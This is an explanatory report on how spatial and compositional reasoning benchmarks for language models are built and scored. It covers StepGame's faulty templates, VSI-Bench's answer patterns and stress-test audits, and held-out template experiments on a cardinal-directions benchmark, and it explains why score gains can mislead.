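# Benchmarking spatial and compositional reasoning in language models: held-out prompt families and misleading score gains

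## What do spatial benchmarks ask, and what is a prompt family?

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are in relation to one another, such as which way a lake lies from the path along its shore, or where a circle has to go to sit below a square. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue or answer text, and many current models also take images and video. Researchers measure a model's spatial reasoning with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Most spatial benchmarks are written by a generator that fills the gaps in a few sentence patterns, which makes them easy to produce and mark. But a model may improve merely by getting used to the patterns, so researchers who want to measure the skill keep some patterns out of training and test the model on those.

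### Scores and guess rates

Each answer usually scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's accuracy is the average score over all questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats this method as the standard case in a more general formula.

An accuracy figure should be read alongside the guess rate, which is the accuracy of random answering. It is 25% with four options and 12.5% with eight compass directions. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 3,892 questions about scenes described in words to people and to models. The guess rate was 27.3%, slightly above 25% because one group of questions had a guess rate of 50%. People scored 74.4% and the best model they tested scored 59.5%. The model therefore covered about two thirds of the distance from the guess rate to the human score, although its raw score was four fifths of the human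 one.

In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026), a small Google model scored 4.38% on questions with eight possible answers, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. In most of its wrong answers, the model repeated a direction already in the question.

The other basic distinction is between the training set, the examples from which a model learns, and the test set, the examples on which researchers score it. A present-day model has already learned from a vast training set, much of it text from the web. Researchers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand questions about directions. If accuracy on the test set rises afterwards, what has improved depends on how the test set differs from the training set.

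### Relations in text

The oldest relevant benchmark is bAbI, a set of 20 small reading tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated from a simulated world in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Two of the tasks are spatial. In task 17, the model reads, for example, that a triangle is to the right of a blue square and that a red square is on top of the blue square, and has to say whether the red square is to the left of the triangle (yes). In task 19, the model has to find a path between two places. If the den is east of the hallway and the kitchen is north of the hallway, the path from the den to the kitchen is west, then north.

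Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) designed *StepGame* to have longer chains and more varied language. They asked crowdworkers to describe in their own words where one object was relative to another, then turned the descriptions into sentence patterns: 23 for left and right, 27 for above and below, and 26 for the diagonals. Each story contains up to ten such statements in shuffled order, and the question is about the relation between two of the objects. A hop is a stated relation that the model has to chain with others to reach the answer. The nine possible answers are the eight directions and "overlap", so the guess rate is one in nine.

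A two-hop question shows what the chaining involves. Suppose that A is above B, and B is left of C. Where is A, seen from C? Write each relation as a step on a grid, with the first number counting steps to the right and the second counting steps up. "Above" is then (0,1) and "left of" is (−1,0). Put C at (0,0). B is one step to its left, at (−1,0), and A is one step up from B:

(0,1) + (−1,0) = (−1,1)

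One step left and one step up is upper left, a relation that no sentence in the story states. Deriving an unstated relation by combining stated ones is called composition, and it is the core of most text-based spatial tests. The reverse question, where C lies from A, only requires changing the signs, which gives (1,−1), or lower right.

This is easy for a conventional program. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, matched each StepGame sentence against the list of patterns, looked up its step and used a logic program to add the steps. The method used no language model, and it made no errors once they had corrected some faulty patterns. But it needed the list of patterns in advance, and a language model is interesting for this job because it might not.

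StepGame's grid also gives every relation a fixed angle and distance. If A is left of B and B is right of C, the steps cancel to (0,0) and the answer is "overlap". In ordinary English, the position of A relative to C would be open because the distances aren't given, so a model that fails on such an item may have reasoned sensibly about everyday language. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) points out that fixing angles and distances guarantees a single answer to every question but limits how complex the questions can get.

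### Pictures, video and drawings

In an image benchmark, the model has to find the spatial relation in the picture. Wang, Ming and colleagues, in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (2024), built maps, mazes and grids in three versions: as text, as an image and as both together. On the grids, the text-only model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from the text, while an image-reading model built on it scored 47.1% from the picture. A low score on an image benchmark can therefore come from poor reading of the picture or from poor reasoning about it, and the score alone does not show which.

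Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, also wrote parallel text and image versions of tests from psychology. In one test, the model must imagine standing next to a bat and facing a book, then pick the direction of an apple from four options, so a score near chance is about 25%. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 question-answer pairs about videos.

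The third kind of task is drawing. SVG is a text-based image format in which a file lists shapes with their coordinates and a browser displays them as a picture. A model that has never processed an image can therefore still draw one by writing SVG code. *VectorGym* (2026) names rectangles, circles and paths as the basic shapes in its instructions to models.

Scoring a drawing is harder than scoring a one-word answer. For prompts with two objects and one stated relation, such as a purple square to the left of a blue circle, *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that finds the two shapes in the code, compares their centres, checks for overlap if the relation requires it, and returns pass or fail. This works for squares and circles but would not work well for an archer's bow, because no simple formula determines whether the arrow is in the right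 place. For such pictures, *CANVAS* (2026) uses a second model as a judge to score the correctness of positions from 0 to 1. The judge can score far more kinds of picture, but its own spatial mistakes affect the results.

A bad drawing can also have more than one cause. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) separates two of them in eight models trained only on text and code. When the prompt specified the whole geometry, all eight reliably turned it into code. When the prompt was loose and the model had to compose the picture itself, results varied widely between models. The output format also affected layout scores, which were higher for every model when it wrote raw SVG instead of procedural drawing code.

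### Templates and prompt families

A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, tested 28 models on a benchmark built from six templates. One begins "You are walking [south] along the [east] shore of a lake", and the model must then give the direction of the lake (west). The others concern a park with a bandstand in the middle, a road, an island in the sea, and variants of the lake and the island in which the walker turns round. The slots take ten ways of moving, from walking to unicycling, six grammatical persons, eight headings, and two possible sides for each heading. With six templates, that makes 6 × 10 × 6 × 8 × 2 = 5,760 questions.

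Spatial benchmarks are normally built from templates. Of the seven earlier benchmarks that Guo and colleagues list for comparison, six have template-made questions. Drawing tests can use templates too. The programmer Simon Willison describes prompts of the form "Generate an SVG of [A] [doing] [B]", which grew out of a joke test about a pelican and which Willison (2025) credits to Tom Gally.

A prompt family is the set of all prompts that share one structure and require the same inference, usually generated from one template or a few similar ones. Rewriting the lake question as "Heading south, you follow a lake's eastern shore; where is the water?" creates a new template in the same family. The island question is worded almost identically to the lake question but belongs to a different family because it requires a different inference. The water is to the east of someone walking on an island's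 east shore, but to the west of someone walking on a lake's east shore.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) also group spatial tasks by inference, dividing them into combining pairwise relations, turning a scene or viewpoint, and tracking a position through a series of moves. They argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has formed some representation of the space or has learned patterns of wording. Holding prompts out of training is one way to investigate this without examining the model's internals.

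### Five levels of holding out

Researchers can vary how much they hold out. Most of the examples below follow the lake-and-island benchmark, on which Andreakis and colleagues ran many held-out splits. The example on combinations extends the two-hop example.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | A random 78% of all questions go into training and the remainder into the test. |
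| Slot words | No training question contains "unicycling", and every test question does. |
| Combinations | "Above" and "left of" both occur in training, but never in the same two-hop story. The test stories pair them. |
| Templates | Training covers the lake, the park and the island. The test is about the road. |
| Rules | Training covers only the lake, where the answer is the opposite of the shore in the question. The test is about the island, where the answer is the same as the shore. |

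A held-out composition is a combination that does not appear in training, although each of its parts does. A held-out family is a prompt family that researchers use only for testing.

Most reported splits are random, and a random split tests only whether the model can answer new questions of a familiar sort. The way of moving and the grammatical person don't affect the answer, so the 5,760 questions contain only 96 distinct problems, each in 60 wordings. If 78% of the questions go into training at random, about 47 of the 60 wordings of each problem are in the training set, and the chance that a given problem is missing from it is around 1 in 10 to the power of 39. Practically every test question therefore has dozens of near-duplicates in the training set, and a lookup table with 96 entries would score 100%.

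Larger benchmarks avoid near-duplicates between training and test examples, but the underlying problem remains. StepGame has 10,400 possible one-hop examples and more than 23 million two-hop ones, not counting differences in wording. Shi and colleagues found no overlap between its training and test sets from two hops upward, but the sentences in both sets still came from the same pool of templates.

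The other levels also need care. A new slot word may have no bearing on the answer, like "unicycling", or it may determine the answer, like "north-east". Withholding the second kind matters much more. A new template may closely resemble one in training. The road template shares the phrase "side of" with the park template, and in both the answer is the opposite of the side in the question, so holding out the road template does not hold out a whole family. A new rule can be a fair test even though nothing in the lake questions implies where the sea is, because the model's earlier training included islands. The test measures whether the model still uses that knowledge after fine-tuning or applies the lake rule to everything with a shore.

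### Contamination, task training and benchmaxxing

This assumes that someone controls the training set, but for most models on the market, outsiders do not know what it contains. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that third parties cannot measure the overlap without access to the data. A high score then has three possible causes.

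Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close rewordings of them, in the training data. It can occur between a published benchmark's own training and test sets. Shi and colleagues found that 23.2% of the test items in task 17 of bAbI also appear in the training set. For task 19, they compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and found an overlap of 80.2%.

A developer may train a model on the same kind of task as a test without using the test itself, for example by including thousands of multiple-choice questions because users ask such questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard this as malpractice, but they show that it can badly distort comparisons. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute by 7 points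 on a test of general knowledge and by 19 on school mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data, the difference shrank to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero, which showed that much of the apparent progress had come from practice with the type of question.

Benchmaxxing is optimising a model for high scores on particular benchmarks. Sources differ on what the term covers. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, applies it to the result, meaning score gains that come from peculiarities of the benchmark rather than better transcription. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (2026), apply it to the method of training on artificial data that closely resembles a benchmark without containing its test set. They found that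 such data can inflate a score as much as training on the test set. It seems better to distinguish the practice from its result, because a developer who aims at a benchmark may also improve the underlying skill, and the size of that improvement has to be measured.

When a test is made from templates, benchmaxxing can also become contamination. Someone who writes new shore-and-lake questions to raise a score is benchmaxxing. If they use the original six templates and word lists, they will eventually produce the actual test questions, which is also contamination.

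The three cases call for different responses from anyone who relies on a score, say to choose a model that will give directions to a delivery robot. A contaminated score is nearly useless for predicting how the model will do on new questions. After task training, the model may really be better at that type of question, but a lower-scoring model might catch up with the same fine-tuning. After benchmaxxing, the score may hold for the benchmark's phrasing but drop when the customer words a question differently. The ranking of models can also change. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a model whose training data was chosen to match a core group of benchmarks came first on that group but only third on tasks outside it.

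## Can a model score well by learning the templates and answer patterns?

Yes, but how much this helps depends on the benchmark. On StepGame, a list of the sentence templates is enough to interpret the sentences, but a model still has to add up longer chains of relations. On VSI-Bench, a video benchmark, a language model that received no frames gained almost 18 points by learning which answers are typical.

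### Faulty templates in StepGame

StepGame's generator picks a relation, such as "right", and then a random template to express it. The answer key is based on the relation, and nothing checks that the sentence expresses it. Li and colleagues found that 14 of the 214 templates were wrong. Nine of these swap the two objects, so the story puts B to the right of A when the answer key has A to the right of B. Another reads "diagonally left and above" but names the same object twice, so readers can't tell what the object is above.

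Fourteen in 214 is only 6.5%, which sounds tolerable. But every hop adds a sentence to the story, and every sentence is another chance of a fault. Among one-hop questions, which contain a single sentence, 7.64% had a faulty one. If the generator picks its templates independently, the share of questions with at least one faulty sentence after k hops should be:

1 − (1 − 0.0764)^k

For ten hops this gives 1 − 0.9236^10 = 54.8%. The counts by Li and colleagues follow the formula closely.

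| Hops | Questions with a faulty sentence | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64% | 7.64% (starting value) |
| 2 | 15.03% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 32.54% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 54.29% | 54.8% |

The rise comes from the same small error rate compounding over more sentences, so it needs no other explanation, such as worse templates in the longer stories. In the version of StepGame with distracting sentences, which has more sentences per question, the share was 20.43% at one hop and 74.21% at ten.

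A faulty sentence in a question doesn't necessarily make the answer key wrong. The generator picks any two objects in the chain for the question, and only the sentences between them matter. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) points out that StepGame's "ten-hop" questions need up to ten steps, and many need fewer. If every pair of the eleven objects is equally likely, an average of four of the ten sentences lie between the two, and about 26% of ten-hop questions have a fault that could affect the answer. Even then, the answer may still be correct. For example, if four steps lead right and the story reverses one of them, the object still ends up on the right.

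On average, 53% of the questions in the version with distracting sentences contain a faulty sentence, but far fewer have wrong labels. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, checked 1,000 questions from that version, 100 for each number of hops, and found 107 wrong labels.

### A model that learned the mistakes

The faulty templates also created an accidental test of whether a model understands a sentence or has only learned which answer the key associates with it. Both kinds of model normally give the same answer, but they give different answers where the template is wrong.

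Yang and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate each sentence into a formal statement, and a logic program to work out the answer. GPT-3 was given a few example translations but was not trained on StepGame. This system scored 92.6% on one-hop questions. That is about the highest score possible from reading every sentence correctly, because the answer key contradicts the sentence in roughly 7.6% of cases. Yet SynSup, an earlier model fine-tuned on StepGame's own training questions, scored 98.6%.

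SynSup beat a correct reader by six points, which is hard to do without repeating the errors in the answer key. Yang and colleagues conclude that training had taught SynSup to reproduce the dataset's mistakes. This is stronger evidence of template learning than a high score on an error-free benchmark, where learned templates and correct reasoning would be indistinguishable.

SynSup lost its advantage as the chains grew longer. It had learned the sentences, including their errors, much better than it had learned to combine them. At four hops it scored 79.1%, compared with 93.8% for the system with the logic program. At ten hops it scored 45.7%, compared with 88.3%.

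### The solver with a list of templates

The error-free solver by Li and colleagues interprets StepGame sentences using only the list of templates. For instance, "J is at O's 6 o'clock" matches a template that means "below", so the solver records below(J, O) without needing any general knowledge of clock faces.

A logic program then adds the grid steps, as in the two-hop example above. The order of the sentences doesn't matter, because the program can use a statement once it has a position for one of the two objects. At the end it discards the distance and keeps only the signs, so (−3,0) becomes "left" and (−3,2) becomes "upper left".

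The solver's perfect score shows that a list of wordings can replace any understanding of StepGame's language. The wordings are varied but limited in number, so a model trained on thousands of questions has ample opportunity to learn what each one means. Its score would then be weak evidence that it can interpret sentences worded in other ways, which the solver couldn't do either.

But the list alone doesn't answer a ten-hop question, since the logic program still has to combine the steps using hand-written rules. A model also couldn't realistically memorise whole stories, because there are far too many. A high score on long chains is therefore still evidence of composition, at least on a grid where every step has the same length.

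Language models have also been better at reading individual relations than at combining them. When Li and colleagues used GPT-3 for the translation and kept the logic program, the system made two errors in 1,000 corrected questions. GPT-4, answering directly without the program, got all the one-hop questions right but only 25% of the ten-hop ones. That test had just 20 questions for each number of hops, so the exact figures are uncertain, but faulty templates can't explain such a large drop, because the questions had been corrected.

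A newer model did better, but its accuracy still fell as the number of hops increased. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 125 questions for each number of hops. Given only the text, it scored 99% at one hop and 58% at ten. They then had the model extract the relations, used a program to arrange the objects on a grid, and gave the model the grid. This raised the ten-hop score to 84% but lowered the one-hop score to 92%. Translating the text into a grid introduces a few errors, so it helps only when a question requires combining many relations.

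GPT-5.1 averaged 74.3% over all ten StepGame levels, but this average combines near-perfect reading with much weaker chaining, so the scores by number of hops are more useful. The one-hop score is the most susceptible to template learning.

### Training on the test set as an audit

The objects in StepGame are letters and the relations are random, so without the story, the question gives almost no clue to the answer. But when questions are about real rooms, a model can learn from the answers that beds are about two metres long and that there are usually a few chairs and one fridge. It can then answer without using the picture.

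Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, devised an audit for this problem, the Test-set Stress-Test, which designers can run before they release a benchmark. The title is a deliberate provocation, since training on the test set is normally cheating. Here the trained model is a measuring instrument that nobody intends to use for anything else. The procedure is a standard one called k-fold cross-validation, usually with k = 5:

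1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model on four of the folds. It gets the questions, the answer options and the correct answers, but no images or video.
3. Score the model on the remaining fold.
4. Start again from the original model with a different fold left out, until each fold has served as the test once.

Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it. Brown and colleagues call this the bias score, s(x), where x is the question. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option without seeing the picture. For a question with a numerical answer, s(x) depends on how close the estimate is, with full credit for an error below 5% and none for an error of 50% or more.

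The average of s(x) over all questions measures how much of the benchmark this model can solve blind. Brown and colleagues subtract the model's score from before the fine-tuning, which reflects what it already knew, and the remainder is what it learned from the other folds. They used Qwen2-7B, a small open language model, and the procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

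| Benchmark | Content | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Questions selected because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Questions that call for specialist knowledge | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

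(The gains come from unrounded scores.)

The two benchmarks made from templates stand out. On VSI-Bench the gain was larger for numerical questions (21.9 points) than for multiple choice (13.6).

Some of these figures depend on how the test was run and scored. The CV-Bench gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the run or changed the folds. On MMMU, the model's first choice was right 5.4 points more often, but the probability it gave to the correct option did not increase. Random folds can also separate two questions about the same video, so that training on one helps the model answer the other. When the researchers kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the VSI-Bench gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of it came from patterns that hold across scenes.

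### What the patterns are

The simplest pattern is in the counting questions of VSI-Bench. *ReVSI* (2026), an independent audit of the benchmark, found that the answer is "2" in 53% of them, and that always answering "2" scores 62%. The score is higher than 53% presumably because "2" earns partial credit when the answer is 3. To avoid trivial questions, the designers had left out objects that appear only once, which made "2" the smallest possible answer and by far the most common one.

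Object sizes are nearly as predictable. All these questions use one template, which asks for an object's longest dimension in centimetres, and only the object's name changes. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned this average can answer accurately without the video. The average is of little use for ceiling lights, which have a mean of 71.8 cm and a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a much simpler statistical model, on hand-made features of the questions. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object and scored 61.4% on object size, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer.

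In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that mention one. This pattern has a physical cause, because photographs tend to have small things in front and large furniture behind. But a model that has learned it can answer most of these questions correctly without judging depth.

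In *Beyond 3D VQAs*, Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked the size patterns another way, by giving video models the average sizes from VSI-Bench in the prompt, alongside the video. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.47 to 0.64 on object size and from 0.24 to 0.38 on room size, where 1 is a perfect score. The averages were taken from the benchmark's own answers, including the answer to the question being asked, so these gains somewhat overstate what someone without access to the answers could achieve. Still, the only hint the model got about rooms was one number, 20.5 square metres.

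Knowing the usual size of a dishwasher is useful for many purposes, but it becomes a shortcut when a benchmark is supposed to test whether the model can measure things in a video.

### Why an ordinary blind test misses this

The usual safeguard is to measure a model's blind score, meaning its score on the benchmark from the text alone. If that score is near the guess rate, the questions seem to require the images. But this test only covers what the model can already do, and a benchmark often has patterns that no model would know in advance, such as "2" being the right answer to more than half the counting questions.

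Brown and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B, before any training on the benchmarks, scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar. Both scores are about what guessing gives, so a blind test would find no problem with either benchmark. After training on the other folds, the model gained 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU shows the reverse. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, so a blind test would indicate a problem. But training on the other folds hardly helped Qwen2-7B. The blind success seems to come from general knowledge, so a designer would need a remedy other than rebalancing the answers.

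Neither test can prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts. A stronger text-only model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and text-only models cannot detect shortcuts in the pictures.

### Ten thousand questions from the same generator

A developer doesn't need the test questions to learn these patterns. To show this, Brown and colleagues built VSI-Train-10k, a training set of 10,000 questions that uses the templates and methods of VSI-Bench but takes its scenes from the training portions of the underlying video collections. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on this set and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the video.

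| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The second column shows that the model did better without the video after fine-tuning than it had done with the video before fine-tuning. It is therefore doubtful that the gain in the first column means the model became much better at spatial reasoning.

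The experiment shows that a 20-point gain on VSI-Bench, after training on similar questions, is not by itself evidence of better spatial reasoning. Subtraction leaves 1.6 points, but this may understate the real improvement. The model may have become better at reading the video on questions it could also answer from patterns, and the subtraction counts that improvement as zero. Other tests are needed to find out whether such training helps beyond VSI-Bench.

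### Removing the exploitable questions

One remedy is to delete the questions with the highest bias scores. Brown and colleagues do this in rounds, which they call iterative bias pruning. They compute s(x) for every question, remove a batch with the highest scores, and rerun the audit on the rest. They stop after removing a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a chosen limit. Repeating the audit matters because every removal changes the patterns. For example, if the first batch removes many of the counting questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess.

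The published VSI-Bench-Debiased came from a pilot, not from this procedure. In the pilot, the researchers wrote filters by hand for each type of question, for example to remove objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54.0%.

The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score without video fell from 44.7 on the full benchmark to 32.0 on the debiased version, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from which questions were removed. The automatic procedure, run separately within each question type and removing the same share, gave a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points, which is better than random removal but worse than the hand-written filters.

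On the debiased questions, training on VSI-Train-10k raised the score by 17.4 points with video and by 11.7 without. More of the gain depends on the video than before debiasing, but the 11.7-point gain without video means that many learnable patterns remain. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the debiased set.

The filters left only 2,362 questions and changed the mix. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the share of relative-direction questions that were easy rose from 22% to 55%. That is a serious distortion for anyone interested in spatial reasoning in particular, and Brown and colleagues recommend the debiased set as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

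The list of questions to delete also depends on which model the researchers use to pick them. When they used the language model to pick 200 questions and the random forest to pick 1,000, only 68 were on both lists.

### Did a particular model use the shortcut?

A high bias score for a question means that a text-only model could answer it correctly after training on similar questions and their answers. It doesn't mean that another model got it right that way. If a video shows two chairs, a model that counts them and a model that always answers "2" will both be correct.

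*SpatialDuet* (2026) describes a system that sends each question to one of two specialised models. The system beat an existing video model, Cambrian-S-3B, by 6.87 points on a test portion of VSI-Bench, and its lead was similar on the debiased questions in that portion. The lead should have shrunk on those questions if it had come from the patterns that the filters target, so those patterns probably don't explain it.

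A drop in one model's score between the two versions is harder to interpret. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models fell by only 6.3 points, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0, and takes this as a sign of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B, which was not fine-tuned on such questions, also fell, from 36.7 to 31.3. Any model's score should drop somewhat, because the filtered version keeps objects of unusual size, which are harder to judge even for a model that uses the video. A small drop is also weak evidence of spatial understanding when answer patterns still help on the remaining questions. Scores without video on both versions would be more informative.

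The most direct check is to change the video so that the learned pattern gives the wrong answer, much as the faulty templates did in StepGame. *ReVSI* includes videos with every frame showing the queried object removed. A model that counts the chairs should now answer zero, whereas one that has learned to answer "2" will probably still do so. Models fine-tuned on spatial questions often reported objects that were no longer shown. For questions about object size, *ReVSI* replaced the whole video with black frames, so a model that relies on the video should fail. Several models, including InternVL3.5, still scored surprisingly well.

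## What happens when a model is trained on some templates and tested on others?

The score on a held-out template depends as much on the templates left in training as on the held-out template itself. In experiments by Andreakis and colleagues, a small model trained on five templates answered every question from an unseen sixth template correctly, but only 13.96% of them when trained on just three of those five. Their benchmark is simple enough that readers can work out what each split tests.

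### Six templates and two rules

Each of the six templates in the cardinal-directions benchmark by Cohn and Blackwell produces 960 of its 5,760 questions.

| Template | Example situation | Asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Walking south along the east shore of a lake | The lake | West |
| Lake with turn | The same, then turning to walk back | The lake | West |
| Park | Walking south along the east side of a park | The bandstand in the centre | West |
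| Road | Walking east along the south side of a road that runs east to west | The road | North |
| Island | Walking south along the east shore of an island | The sea | East |
| Island with turn | The same, then turning to walk back | The sea | East |

A grid shows why the lake and island questions have opposite answers. Put the centre of the lake at (0,0), with the first number counting steps east. A walker on the east shore is at (1,0), and the direction of the lake is the lake's position minus the walker's:

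(0,0) − (1,0) = (−1,0), or west

Now put the centre of an island at (0,0). The walker on its east shore is again at (1,0), but the sea starts further out, at (2,0):

(2,0) − (1,0) = (1,0), or east

Neither calculation uses the heading, which is always at right angles to the side because someone following an east shore has to walk north or south. Turning round doesn't change the answer either, because compass directions don't turn with the walker. The six templates therefore need only two rules. The answer is the opposite of the side in the question for the lake, park and road templates, and the same as the side for the island templates. A program that always answered with the opposite would score 66.7%.

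In 2024, the best of eight large models without special training scored 59.5%, less than that program would. In 2025, when Cohn and Blackwell had extended the test to 28 models, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored highest, with 92%. The road template was the hardest. Even o1 got only 55% of the road questions right, and GPT-4.5 got all of them wrong but every other question right. The wording may be part of the problem, because "In which direction is the road?" could also mean which way the road runs. Cohn and Blackwell accept that the question is ambiguous but doubt that this explains the whole effect.

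A model that confuses the lake with the island would give an answer 180 degrees off. That was the most common error for five of the models, but eleven others were most often off by 90 degrees. So large models did not usually apply the lake rule to islands, though a small model can learn to do so from fine-tuning.

### Eleven training splits

Andreakis and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model that had scored 4.38% on the benchmark before training. They repeated this with eleven different training sets, keeping the other settings fixed.

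| No. | Held out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random 22% of all questions | 100% |
| 2 | Every template except the lake | 58.73% |
| 3 | The road and both templates with a turn | 61.01% |
| 4 | The road | 100% |
| 5 | All questions with one particular answer, such as north | 93.89% |
| 6 | 20% of the questions for each verb | 100% |
| 7 | 20% of the questions for each grammatical person | 100% |
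| 8 | 20% of the questions for each direction | 100% |
| 9 | The verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100% |
| 10 | The subject "She is" | 100% |
| 11 | The directions "north-east" and "south-west" | 33.33% |

Experiments 1, 6, 7 and 8 are the least informative, because nearly every test question has close copies in the training set. Experiments 9 and 10 are a little harder, because the test words did not appear in the fine-tuning data. But those words never affect the answer, so the perfect scores show only that the model had learned to ignore them. Many larger models without fine-tuning had not learned to do this, and their accuracy varied with the verb and the pronoun.

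Experiment 2 tested whether training on the lake template would carry over to the other five. The model scored 58.73% overall, but it got 0% on both island templates and about 98% on the other three. It had learned to answer with the opposite of the side and did so wherever there was a shore. Guessing would have scored 12.5%, so the zero suggests that the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. Someone who tested it only on the lake with a turn, the park and the road would have concluded that it could handle unseen templates.

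In experiment 5, the model never saw one of the eight directions as a correct answer during fine-tuning, and was then tested on the 720 questions with that answer. It made 44 mistakes, all on the park template, so its accuracy was 63% on the park questions and 100% on the other five templates. A lookup table of the training questions and answers could not have done this, because it would not have contained the correct answer. The model must have learned something more general, such as how to reverse a direction, probably with help from its original training, in which all eight words occur.

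Withholding two direction words hurt performance far more in experiment 11. The split may have removed more than those two words. Every diagonal question pairs either north-east or south-west with either north-west or south-east. If the researchers removed every training question containing "north-east" or "south-west", they removed all the diagonal questions, and the model trained only on north, south, east and west.

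The model then scored 0% on the island templates and exactly 50% on the other four. Andreakis and colleagues report that it answered the island questions by repeating the walker's heading, which is never correct. They think it also worked from the heading instead of the side on the other templates. Turning the heading 90 degrees, always in the same direction, would give the right answer half the time on those templates, which fits the 50% score, while reversing the heading would never give the right answer.

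### Why the road scored both 100% and 13.96%

The road was unseen in three of the experiments, and its score varied widely.

| Templates in training | Accuracy on the road |
|---|---|
| Lake | At least 93.6% |
| Lake, park, island | 13.96% |
| Lake, park, island, and both templates with a turn | 100% |

The first figure is a lower bound. The model made 61 errors on the lake-with-a-turn, park and road questions combined, so it missed at most 61 of the 960 road questions.

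Training on the lake template alone was enough for the model to succeed on roads, because the one rule it learned happens to be right for them. Once the island template was added, the model had two opposite rules and had to select one based on the wording, so it no longer succeeded on roads.

The road template shares the phrase "side of" with the park template, which follows the same rule, so its wording should have helped. Andreakis and colleagues use this similarity to explain the perfect score in experiment 4. But the park template was also in the training data in experiment 3, when the road score was 13.96%, so the similarity alone can't explain the difference between the two scores.

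Experiment 4 added the two templates with a turn to the training set. Both end with a clause about turning round that has no effect on the answer. The road template also ends with an irrelevant clause about which way the road runs, and its two extra direction words could mislead the model. Training on the turning clauses probably taught the model to ignore such endings. A later result supports this explanation. When the researchers built a new training set with varied phrases for turning round, the model answered all the road questions correctly without having trained on any roads.

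Another possible explanation is that the model had more training in experiment 4. It was trained on 4,800 questions, two thirds more than the 2,880 in experiment 3, with the same number of passes through the data. Repeating experiment 4 with only 2,880 questions would help to separate the two explanations.

For the other two templates held out in experiment 3, training had already covered the rule, and only the turning clause was new. The model scored 94.06% on the lake with a turn and 75% on the island with a turn. Averaging these scores with the 13.96% would give 61.01% for "unseen templates", which does not reflect the model's performance on any of the three.

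### Examples in the prompt and training on StepGame

An alternative to fine-tuning that requires no training is to put solved questions in the prompt. Andreakis and colleagues tried this with 16 and with 400 examples, drawn from the same training sets and balanced across the eight directions. It worked poorly, and the best score in any of the eleven experiments was 21.44%, with 400 examples.

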